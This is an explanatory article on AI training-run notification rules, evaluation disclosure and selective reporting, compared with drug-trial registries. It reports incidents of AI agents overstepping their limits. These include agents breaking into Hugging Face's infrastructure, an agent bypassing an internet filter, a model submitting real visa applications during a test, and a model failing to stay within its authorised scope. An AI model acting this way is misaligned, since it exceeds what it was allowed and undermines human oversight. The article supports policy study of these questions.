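# Mandatory notification and public disclosure of large AI training runs: effects on research

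## Training runs, evaluations and the two kinds of register

Mandatory notification rules require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a public authority about any exceptionally large training run. Public disclosure rules go further by letting anyone look up that the run took place, how the resulting model did in tests, or both. The European Union already has a notification rule for the largest models. Medicine has much longer experience with public disclosure. US law has required public registration of some drug trials since 1997 and the posting of results since 2007, after a string of cases in which unwelcome findings never reached doctors.

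### Training runs and their size

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A computer sets these numbers by giving the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this across an enormous body of text, code or images. A training run is one continuous effort to produce a model in this way, even if no one outside the company ever uses the model.

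The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single operation such as an addition or multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes this from FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, which measures hardware speed. According to European Commission guidelines quoted in Sayssa's *Training compute* (2025), training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both quadruples it. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that the guidelines accept estimates based on either records of how long the chips ran or the model's design.

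The trade news site PPC Land reports an example from the same guidelines, in which training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common type of AI processor, and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly 500 trillion operations per second on each chip. At the same rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 5.7 million chip-hours, or 24 days on 10,000 chips, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need ten times as many chip-hours.

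Those two figures are compute thresholds, numbers of operations above which a legal duty applies. The EU uses 10^25 for its strictest category, and 10^26 has become a common standard for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Compute is only an indirect sign of danger, but a developer can estimate it before the run begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A fixed threshold catches more models each year because the compute used to train the most advanced ones has grown by a factor of four to five annually. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) therefore also looks at a moving threshold, one tenth of the largest run to date, and forecasts between 6 and 35 released models above it in the coming years, with a median of 14 to 16.

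That forecast covers released models, but a run can end without a release for ordinary reasons. It may have been an experiment from the start. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, describing such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that people in the field often call them "derisking runs". The big run may then produce a model no better than the one the company already sells. Or the developer may judge the model too risky or too expensive to offer, or keep it for internal work such as writing training data for a successor.

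It is hard to tell from outside how many large training runs never lead to a released model, since a list of released models doesn't include them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went on the final runs behind released models. The estimate covers one company in one year, and it measures spending rather than the number of runs. Part of the other 90% paid for things other than training, so the number of large unreleased runs can't be worked out from it.

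### Four types of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, run during or after training. Developers use many, and four types need separate names because a good result means something different in each.

A capability benchmark measures how well a model does useful tasks. An evaluator might take a few hundred bug reports from real software projects, have the model write a fix for each, and use automated tests to check whether the repaired program works. The score is the share of bugs fixed, and a high score helps sell the model.

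A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. One way is to give the model access to an isolated computer network with known security holes and record how far it gets in breaking in. A high score on this kind of evaluation is a warning, although it is also evidence of a powerful model.

The third type, the alignment evaluation, tests whether a model, when left to itself, deceives people, exceeds its instructions or pursues aims its developer did not intend. An evaluator could give the model an office task that goes much faster if it opens a certain folder, forbid it to open that folder, and afterwards ask it what steps it took. Opening the folder and lying about it would be separate failures.

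Finally, a safeguard test checks whether the protections against misuse work. Most commercial models refuse certain requests, and the evaluator might pay skilled testers to spend a fixed number of hours trying to get round the refusals. A model can do well on this test and badly on the dangerous-capability evaluation if it has all the knowledge needed to help make a weapon but refuses every request for it.

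### Telling an authority, listing a run, publishing its results

Notification is a developer's report to an authority that a large run is planned, under way or finished. Under the European rule, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the developer expects it to, as PPC Land reports. The public may learn nothing from such a report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists handing over test results as a separate requirement from notice of the run, but this doesn't inform the public either if only the government receives the results.

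A run register is a public list of training runs. An entry could contain only the developer's name, the date and the rough size of the run. A results database is a public record of evaluation results, favourable or not.

A register of training runs and a database of evaluation results can exist separately, but each then has a gap. Damle, Lurie and Wolfe argued in *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* that a trial register lets outsiders notice when results are missing but gives them nothing to analyse, while a results database provides material to analyse but does little to bring out the results of trials that nobody knows about. The same holds for AI. Suppose a developer trains and tests five models and posts good results for three. Someone who has only the database sees three good models. With a run register as well, that person sees five runs and can ask about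 the other two, but the answer becomes available only if the developer has to post results for every registered run.

Damle and colleagues surveyed the medical databases of July 2007 and found that all four public websites were registers without results. Of the 18 private ones, 17 held results, but participation was voluntary, mostly under rules that each drug company set for itself. Only one company had an outside party verify what it posted.

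### Drug trials that never reached the journals

The case for registers rests on the problem of selective reporting, in which favourable results are published and unfavourable ones are not. It is difficult to measure because unpublished trials are hard to find. To identify them, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it means to rely on, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and submit the results however they turn out. The files therefore contained the whole set of trials, which the researchers could compare with what doctors had been able to read.

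The researchers examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance, and 37 of those appeared in journals as positive. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and 3 were reported as negative or questionable. Nine of the 11 articles that conveyed a positive result left out the result for the main outcome.

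Of the published antidepressant trials, 94% appeared successful, whereas the FDA judged 51% of its full set successful. The average difference in benefit between drug and placebo, on a standard scale, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's full set, so the published trials overstated the benefit by about a third. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies and authors had not submitted the unwelcome results, journals had rejected them, or both. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of reporting bias in 40 medical conditions, so the problem is not limited to antidepressants.

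These trials matter for AI because the FDA had the results of all 74, and the published record was still lopsided. Even very thorough notification to an authority did not by itself correct what everyone else believed.

New York State's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline in 2004, accusing it of suppressing at least four trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The suit cited a 1998 internal memo about releasing the data in a way that would "minimize any potential negative commercial impact" (KFF Health News, *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*). The company settled for $2.5 million and set up an online register of its trials, according to Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*.

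In the same month, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Clinical Trial Registration* announced that 11 leading journals would consider a new trial for publication only if its sponsor had entered it in a free public register before the first patient enrolled. The editors expected companies to object that rivals would see their research plans. They answered that greater public confidence would make up for this disadvantage, but offered no evidence. The policy succeeded at least in increasing registration. Damle and colleagues report that entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose from 13,153 to over 40,000 between 2005 and 2007.

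The official timeline *History, Policies, and Laws* sets out two steps in the legislation. A US law of 1997 created the register for trials of experimental drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases, and the register went online in 2000. A second law, in September 2007, widened the range of trials covered and required summary results for some of them, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The results database opened a year later. The antidepressant study, published in January 2008, quantified a problem that Congress had just tried to fix, so it did not prompt the law.

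There is some sign that the changes helped. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, the paper puts the share of negative trials faithfully reported at 11%, though the original count of 3 in 36 gives 8%. The inflation of the drugs' apparent benefit fell by half. Fifteen negative trials is a small sample, and other things besides the law changed in those years. Still, the results fit the case for registers, because five of the eight negative trials that were not faithfully reported were unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone, and the paper lists no registry number for any of them.

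### The first proposals for AI

The idea of a register entered AI policy soon after ChatGPT's release. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments require developers to register any model at or somewhat above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, and make it unlawful to use an unregistered one. Developers would disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the public database planned in the EU's draft AI Act, arguing that some commercial details deserve protection if companies are to keep innovating.

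A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, set out a longer version of the proposal. The registry would also list the results of any evaluations the developer had carried out, along with training compute and security measures. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and those who failed to comply would face fines set as a percentage of turnover. This registry would also be confidential.

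Despite the name, both plans amount to detailed notification. They also differ from a trial register in what they list. A drug company has to register a trial before it starts, so even an abandoned trial is on record, whereas McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before they deploy it to the public. A run that ended without a release would never be listed. That is reasonable if the aim is to know who is responsible for the models in use, but it is a poor way to catch selective reporting.

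McKernon and colleagues held that a registry could work without hobbling innovation, and they designed theirs to limit paperwork and protect trade secrets. Even with little paperwork, though, a public register could discourage companies from running trials. Companies run trials partly because they can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. If they can no longer hide bad results, some trials may not be worth their cost, as happens in an economic model of trial registers by Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*. If AI developers reason in the same way, a rule that tells outsiders more about each training run could also lead to fewer runs.

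## What current laws make developers report

In the economic model of Dahm and colleagues, drug companies drop some trials because of two rules in combination: they must list every trial publicly at the start and make every result public at the end. An AI law could discourage training runs in the same way only if it imposed comparable requirements. Whether it does depends on when developers must report, who receives the report, and whether it includes test results.

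The table compares the main rules in the United States and the European Union. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule under the order in September 2024 but never finalized it. Both still matter here because they attached a reporting duty to the training run itself, which no later federal measure does.

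| Rule | What triggers the duty | When the developer reports | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Evaluation results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training, or planning to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Before training, then on an ongoing basis | Federal government | Nothing | Safety tests, to the government only | None of its own |
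| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never final) | A run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter | Bureau of Industry and Security | Nothing | Safety tests, to the bureau only | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful failure |
| EU AI Act | A model that reaches 10^25 operations, or that the developer expects to | Within two weeks | European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk | To the Commission, on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
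| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Release of a model with systemic risk | Before release, with later updates | The Commission's AI Office | A summary, where risk management needs one | Yes, to the AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a model above 10^26 operations; a safety incident | At or before release; within 15 days of an incident | The public; the state Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Safety framework and release report | Summary of results on catastrophic risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
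| New York's RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | At or before release; within 72 hours of an incident | The public; a new state office for incidents | Much as in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US task force statement, October 2026 | An incident involving the developer's model | Immediately | Federal government and those affected | No general arrangement | No | None stated |

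### Reports that begin with training

Executive Order 14110 covered any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the finished parameters and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave in harmful or unintended ways. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the order compelled notice before training but did not encourage companies to give the government the models themselves. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

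The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, was responsible for making this reporting routine. BIS ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024 and then proposed reporting requirements for advanced models and large computing clusters, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to the news site Capital Brief, the reports would cover the development of the most advanced models, cybersecurity measures, and red-teaming to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

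Under the proposal, a company would check each quarter whether it was conducting a run above the threshold or planned to start one within six months. If so, it would notify BIS, which would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and include the test results. For the next seven quarters the company would either report again or confirm that it had nothing to report.

This procedure would have covered many runs that never lead to a product. If a company told BIS in April that it planned a large run and dropped it in June, BIS could have asked what happened to it. The public would have learned nothing, because the Defense Production Act protects such answers as confidential. That confidentiality removes the deterrent in Dahm and colleagues' model, because a developer's customers would learn nothing from a report to BIS. A developer might still have feared what officials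 would do with the information, but the proposed rule gave BIS no power to stop a run.

The EU's AI Act also requires notification based on training compute, at a threshold ten times lower. Developers must notify the Commission of any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model falls into this category by default once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model reaches the threshold or when they know that it will. They usually know early because they have to reserve chips in advance, so the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts.

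The developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If it makes no such argument, or the Commission disagrees, the Act requires the Commission to include the model in a public list that it must keep up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list is the closest thing in these rules to a public register of training runs, but it covers models rather than runs, and the Act does not require it to include the date of the run, the amount of compute or any test result.

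The EU AI Act's notification requirement may not cover training runs that end without a release. The Act regulates those who place models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that trains a very large model as an experiment, with no plan to sell it, could therefore argue that it need not notify the Commission. If a company plans to sell the model but changes its mind halfway through, it will already have had to notify.

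The rules also differ in what they count. The proposed US rule applied to a run, so a developer could in principle have stayed below the threshold by dividing the work into shorter runs. The EU and California add up the operations that go into a model, including later rounds of training, so splitting the work would not keep a developer below the threshold. Neither method covers the small experiments that developers carry out before a big run, because most are unlikely to come near the threshold.

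### Reports that begin with release

Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to write a model report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and sets out the evaluations behind that judgement, along with any reports from outside evaluators. Signatories send the full report to the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these models. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. A developer that does not sign must satisfy the Act by other means and give the AI Office its evaluation results on request.

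California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires major AI companies to disclose publicly how they plan to reduce potentially catastrophic risks (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing their general approach to these risks. When they release a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a substantially changed version of one, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need to publish only a basic report on matters such as the model's intended uses.

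Which results become public depends on how the law defines "catastrophic risk". It means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious crimes such as cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The definition clearly covers dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations that bear on loss of control. It doesn't cover capability benchmarks, so the law doesn't require developers to report the scores they most like to advertise. It covers safeguard tests mainly through the developer's account of how it reduces the risks.

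California's law also lets the developer decide which tests to run. The developer must summarise the assessments it made under its own framework, but may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A drug company, by contrast, must name a trial's main outcome in advance and then report it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends California's approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. On this view, the law should first produce evidence about risks, trusting companies to design their own practices while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* also says that California still has to decide how much detail the frameworks must include.

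Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than development or testing. A developer that uses a model only within the company doesn't have to publish a release report. But large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the state may learn about an unreleased model without the public knowing.

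SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi notes. The Illinois law is SB 315. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would originally have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version drops that ban and largely follows California's text, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement about themselves with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. These filings create a register of companies to contact, but they don't show how many training runs each company has carried out.

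### What the rules would record about three runs

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue operates in California and the EU and does three training runs of 2 × 10^26 operations each. It abandons the first model because that model is no better than the one it already sells. It uses the second internally to generate training data, and it releases the third.

The 2024 proposal would have required the company to notify BIS of all three models and share any red-team results BIS asked for. California's law requires it to publish a report on the third model and, if it assessed the risks of using the second internally, to send the state a confidential summary of that assessment. It reports nothing about the first unless a serious incident occurred. In the EU, if the company meant to sell all three models there, it had to notify the Commission of each, but it has to write a model report only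 for the third. If it always meant to keep the second for itself, it may not have had to notify the Commission of that one.

The Californian duty is therefore easier to avoid than one that begins with training. A developer whose model does badly in its risk assessments can shelve it or keep it in-house, and outsiders never see the results. The law could still make some training runs less attractive, because developers can no longer count on selling a risky model without disclosing the risks, but it mainly affects the decision to release. It might leave the number of runs unchanged while increasing the share of models that only the developer's own staff can use.

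California's penalties are unlikely to change that calculation much. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for each violation. The EU's maximum for the same company is about 3%, and it grows with revenue, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe up to €600 million. These fines punish a failure to report or to meet other duties, not a bad test result as such.

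### Incidents during training and testing

A duty to report incidents can reveal facts about a model that the developer never releases. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The individual reports stay confidential, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines the information without naming companies.

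*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident could exclude a computer break-in that damages nothing physical, because its wording on harm to property appears to cover only physical objects. The European Commission has tried to close this gap through its guidelines, which also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure.

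Unlike evaluation results, incident reports are required only when something goes wrong. This matters for selective reporting because outsiders who read ten incident reports cannot tell whether they came from ten runs or a thousand. A company that tests thoroughly may also have more incidents to report than one that hardly tests, so a simple count of incidents is a poor guide to safety.

### The federal position since October 2026

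Until the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order expressly created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It goes further than Biden's order in one respect, because officials may receive the model itself, but it applies shortly before release and companies can decline.

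CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that unreleased models cause in the real world. This gap had become obvious in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. In September CNA, the Singapore news channel, reported that no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Existing duties covered only special cases, such as the requirement that publicly listed companies disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

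The administration changed its tone on 9 October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice version of the form, but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just set up, responded with a statement that all companies developing "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy the harm. The statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, calls notification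 "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

The statement may have little binding force. It cites no statute and mentions no penalty, and Curi and colleagues point out that it leaves enforcement unclear. The memorandum of understanding it refers to is the accord that the leading companies signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The task force gave Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of building a system through which companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems.

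A day later three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits or the oversight its operator imposed. The visa applications would probably count under that definition, but an agent following malicious instructions hidden in a web page would not. The agencies also invite companies to report near-misses. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one of the ten practices is that a developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before a run and begin only when its leadership is satisfied. The developer need not tell the government that the run is about to begin.

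In November the task force moved from warnings to incentives. Officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, so that companies would report serious ones. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, attributes this to an unnamed official, who said older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. Hoefer had identified the same problem. A candid report of what failed and when the company's engineers knew can help others prevent the next incident, but it can also help people sue the company.

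In the most recent federal step, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the signatories of the accord had promised to set up in-house teams and bring in outside auditors to check the safety of their models by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the commitments, as listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), involves giving notice of a training run or publishing test results.

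### Proposals for wider duties

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would bring federal reporting closer to the training stage by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes it as a way to give federal officials a closer look at AI's part in that work. The requirement could cover work done before a model exists, and it would give officials information that compute figures and benchmark scores don't contain. Because it concerns how companies build models, a full record of how each model performed would need a separate requirement.

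Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The new version would override state AI laws only where they are less strict, so stronger state duties could remain in place.

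The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require reports on dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. According to Capitol Releases' *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold, but a developer can hardly know before training how capable a model will be. It may therefore start a run without knowing whether it will have to report, which it would know in advance under a compute threshold.

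### Whether any rule combines early notice with public results

No rule in the table requires both notice at the start of every large run and a public database of all results. Executive Order 14110 required developers to give early notice and test results, but only to the government. California and New York require developers to publish some results, but only for models they release and only on catastrophic risks.

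EU law comes closest to the medical system, because it can require developers to give notice before training begins and it requires the Commission to publish a list of the models concerned. To match that system, it would need at least two more rules. One would require developers to notify the Commission of large runs that they do not expect to lead to a product. The other would require the public list to link each entry to the results of specified tests, including for models that the developer later abandons.

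Outsiders can already combine some of what different governments publish. If a model appears on the EU list but its developer has published no report on it under California's law, the developer may have kept the model back. The model may also have used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Even if the developer did keep the model back, outsiders learn only that it exists, not how it performed in tests.

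## How developers choose which evaluation results to publish

Current laws don't require developers to publish most evaluation results, so outsiders mostly see what the developer chooses to show them. They may not see an unfavourable result because the developer never announced the training run, did not conduct the test, withheld the result, or tested several versions of a model and published only the best result.

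Nobody knows how often each of these happens in AI. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had the results of every one, and no authority has a comparable set for AI models. Researchers can still compare the results developers publish with the results those developers could have published. In 2025, one group of researchers observed the selection as it happened.

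### Runs and models that never come out

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to work out how much training they do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the compute used in the final training run of their main model, and only they gave the total including experiments. IBM also reported that one model cost $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final run of the main training stage and the rest on preparing data, experiments and later training. The models that probably used the most compute, going by Epoch AI's estimates, came from the companies that disclosed least about it.

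When a developer shelves a model after bad test results, the public may first hear of it from a newspaper. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. According to the Reuters summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is a bad result in an alignment evaluation. A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced a pause in training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got past a filter on internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI announced that pause itself, but the account of GPT-6.1 Astra's tests rests on the Journal's reporting. To judge such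 a result, outsiders would need to know which test OpenAI used, how often the model overstepped, and how earlier models did on the same test.

There is better evidence for Meta's delay of a Muse model, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed it publicly in September. He cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the disclosure also helped his argument.

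Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is harder to interpret. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved the model (*Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model*, 2026). Companies also shelve models for ordinary reasons such as cost, so the decision alone is not evidence of a hidden safety problem.

All three companies attract constant press attention. A lesser-known developer could abandon a model after a bad test result without any journalist noticing, and nobody knows how many have. A register of training runs would at least show that such models existed.

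### Tests not made and results kept back

Wan and colleagues' index also shows which kinds of results companies prefer to publish. Three of the subjects into which it groups its questions concern evaluations. The "risks" group covers dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour, but also matters such as bias, so it only roughly matches the four types of evaluation. The "mitigations" group covers measures that reduce risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests.

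| | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of points scored | 40% | 32% | 37% |
| Companies that published results | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Companies whose tests outsiders could repeat | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 | None |

The average scores in the first row are close together, but what companies publish about capabilities differs greatly from what they publish about risks. Nearly every company published capability results. They lost points on capabilities mainly because few provided the code and instructions needed to repeat the tests, and none reported how much of the test material had also been in the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release.

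Wan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company. This can't be the whole explanation, since four companies published risk results. Total scores ranged from 14 to 95 out of 100, and Wan and colleagues conclude that much depends on how highly each company values transparency.

A missing risk result may mean that the company ran no test or that it withheld the result. The index counts both as a failure to disclose, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from companies withholding results. It also covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, before California's law took effect, and more companies may publish risk results now.

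The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two scores are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues had rewritten most of the questions and made some of them stricter, leaving only 9 of the 100 unchanged. Some developers did stop disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes the decline, and adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which cover qualities such as fairness and privacy.

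In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. They looked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. The developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

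Outsiders can make up for some of what developers leave out if they can test the model. They can't do this for matters that only the developer can observe, such as how it obtained its data or what it paid its workers. Reuel and colleagues learned from interviews with developers that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them. The study excluded fields such as biosecurity, so it doesn't measure how often developers withhold dangerous-capability evaluations. Outsiders can't replace those evaluations either when the model stays inside the company.

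Popularity does not seem to push developers towards fuller safety reports either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to run. All but two had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and 376 of the cards contained some safety information. Often this was only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and rules of use. Chae and colleagues counted keywords, a crude measure that is more likely to overstate safety reporting than understate it, because a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a test.

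Even the capability results that companies publish call for some caution. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper introducing a daily test of language models, says evaluation happens largely behind closed doors and notes that outside researchers have measured lower scores on some benchmarks than developers reported. One possible reason is that the developers tested several versions and reported the best.

### Choosing the best of several variants

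Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of chat models run by LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns these votes into a score for each model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

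LMArena lets companies test unreleased models on the site under made-up names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how companies used this option, using records of about two million votes covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the hidden models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in one month, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate Arena ranking for tasks with images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had also submitted models to the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

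Picking the highest of several scores helps a developer in two ways. One variant may really be better than the others, and the scores help the developer find it. Each score also depends partly on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked, so the highest score is probably inflated by luck.

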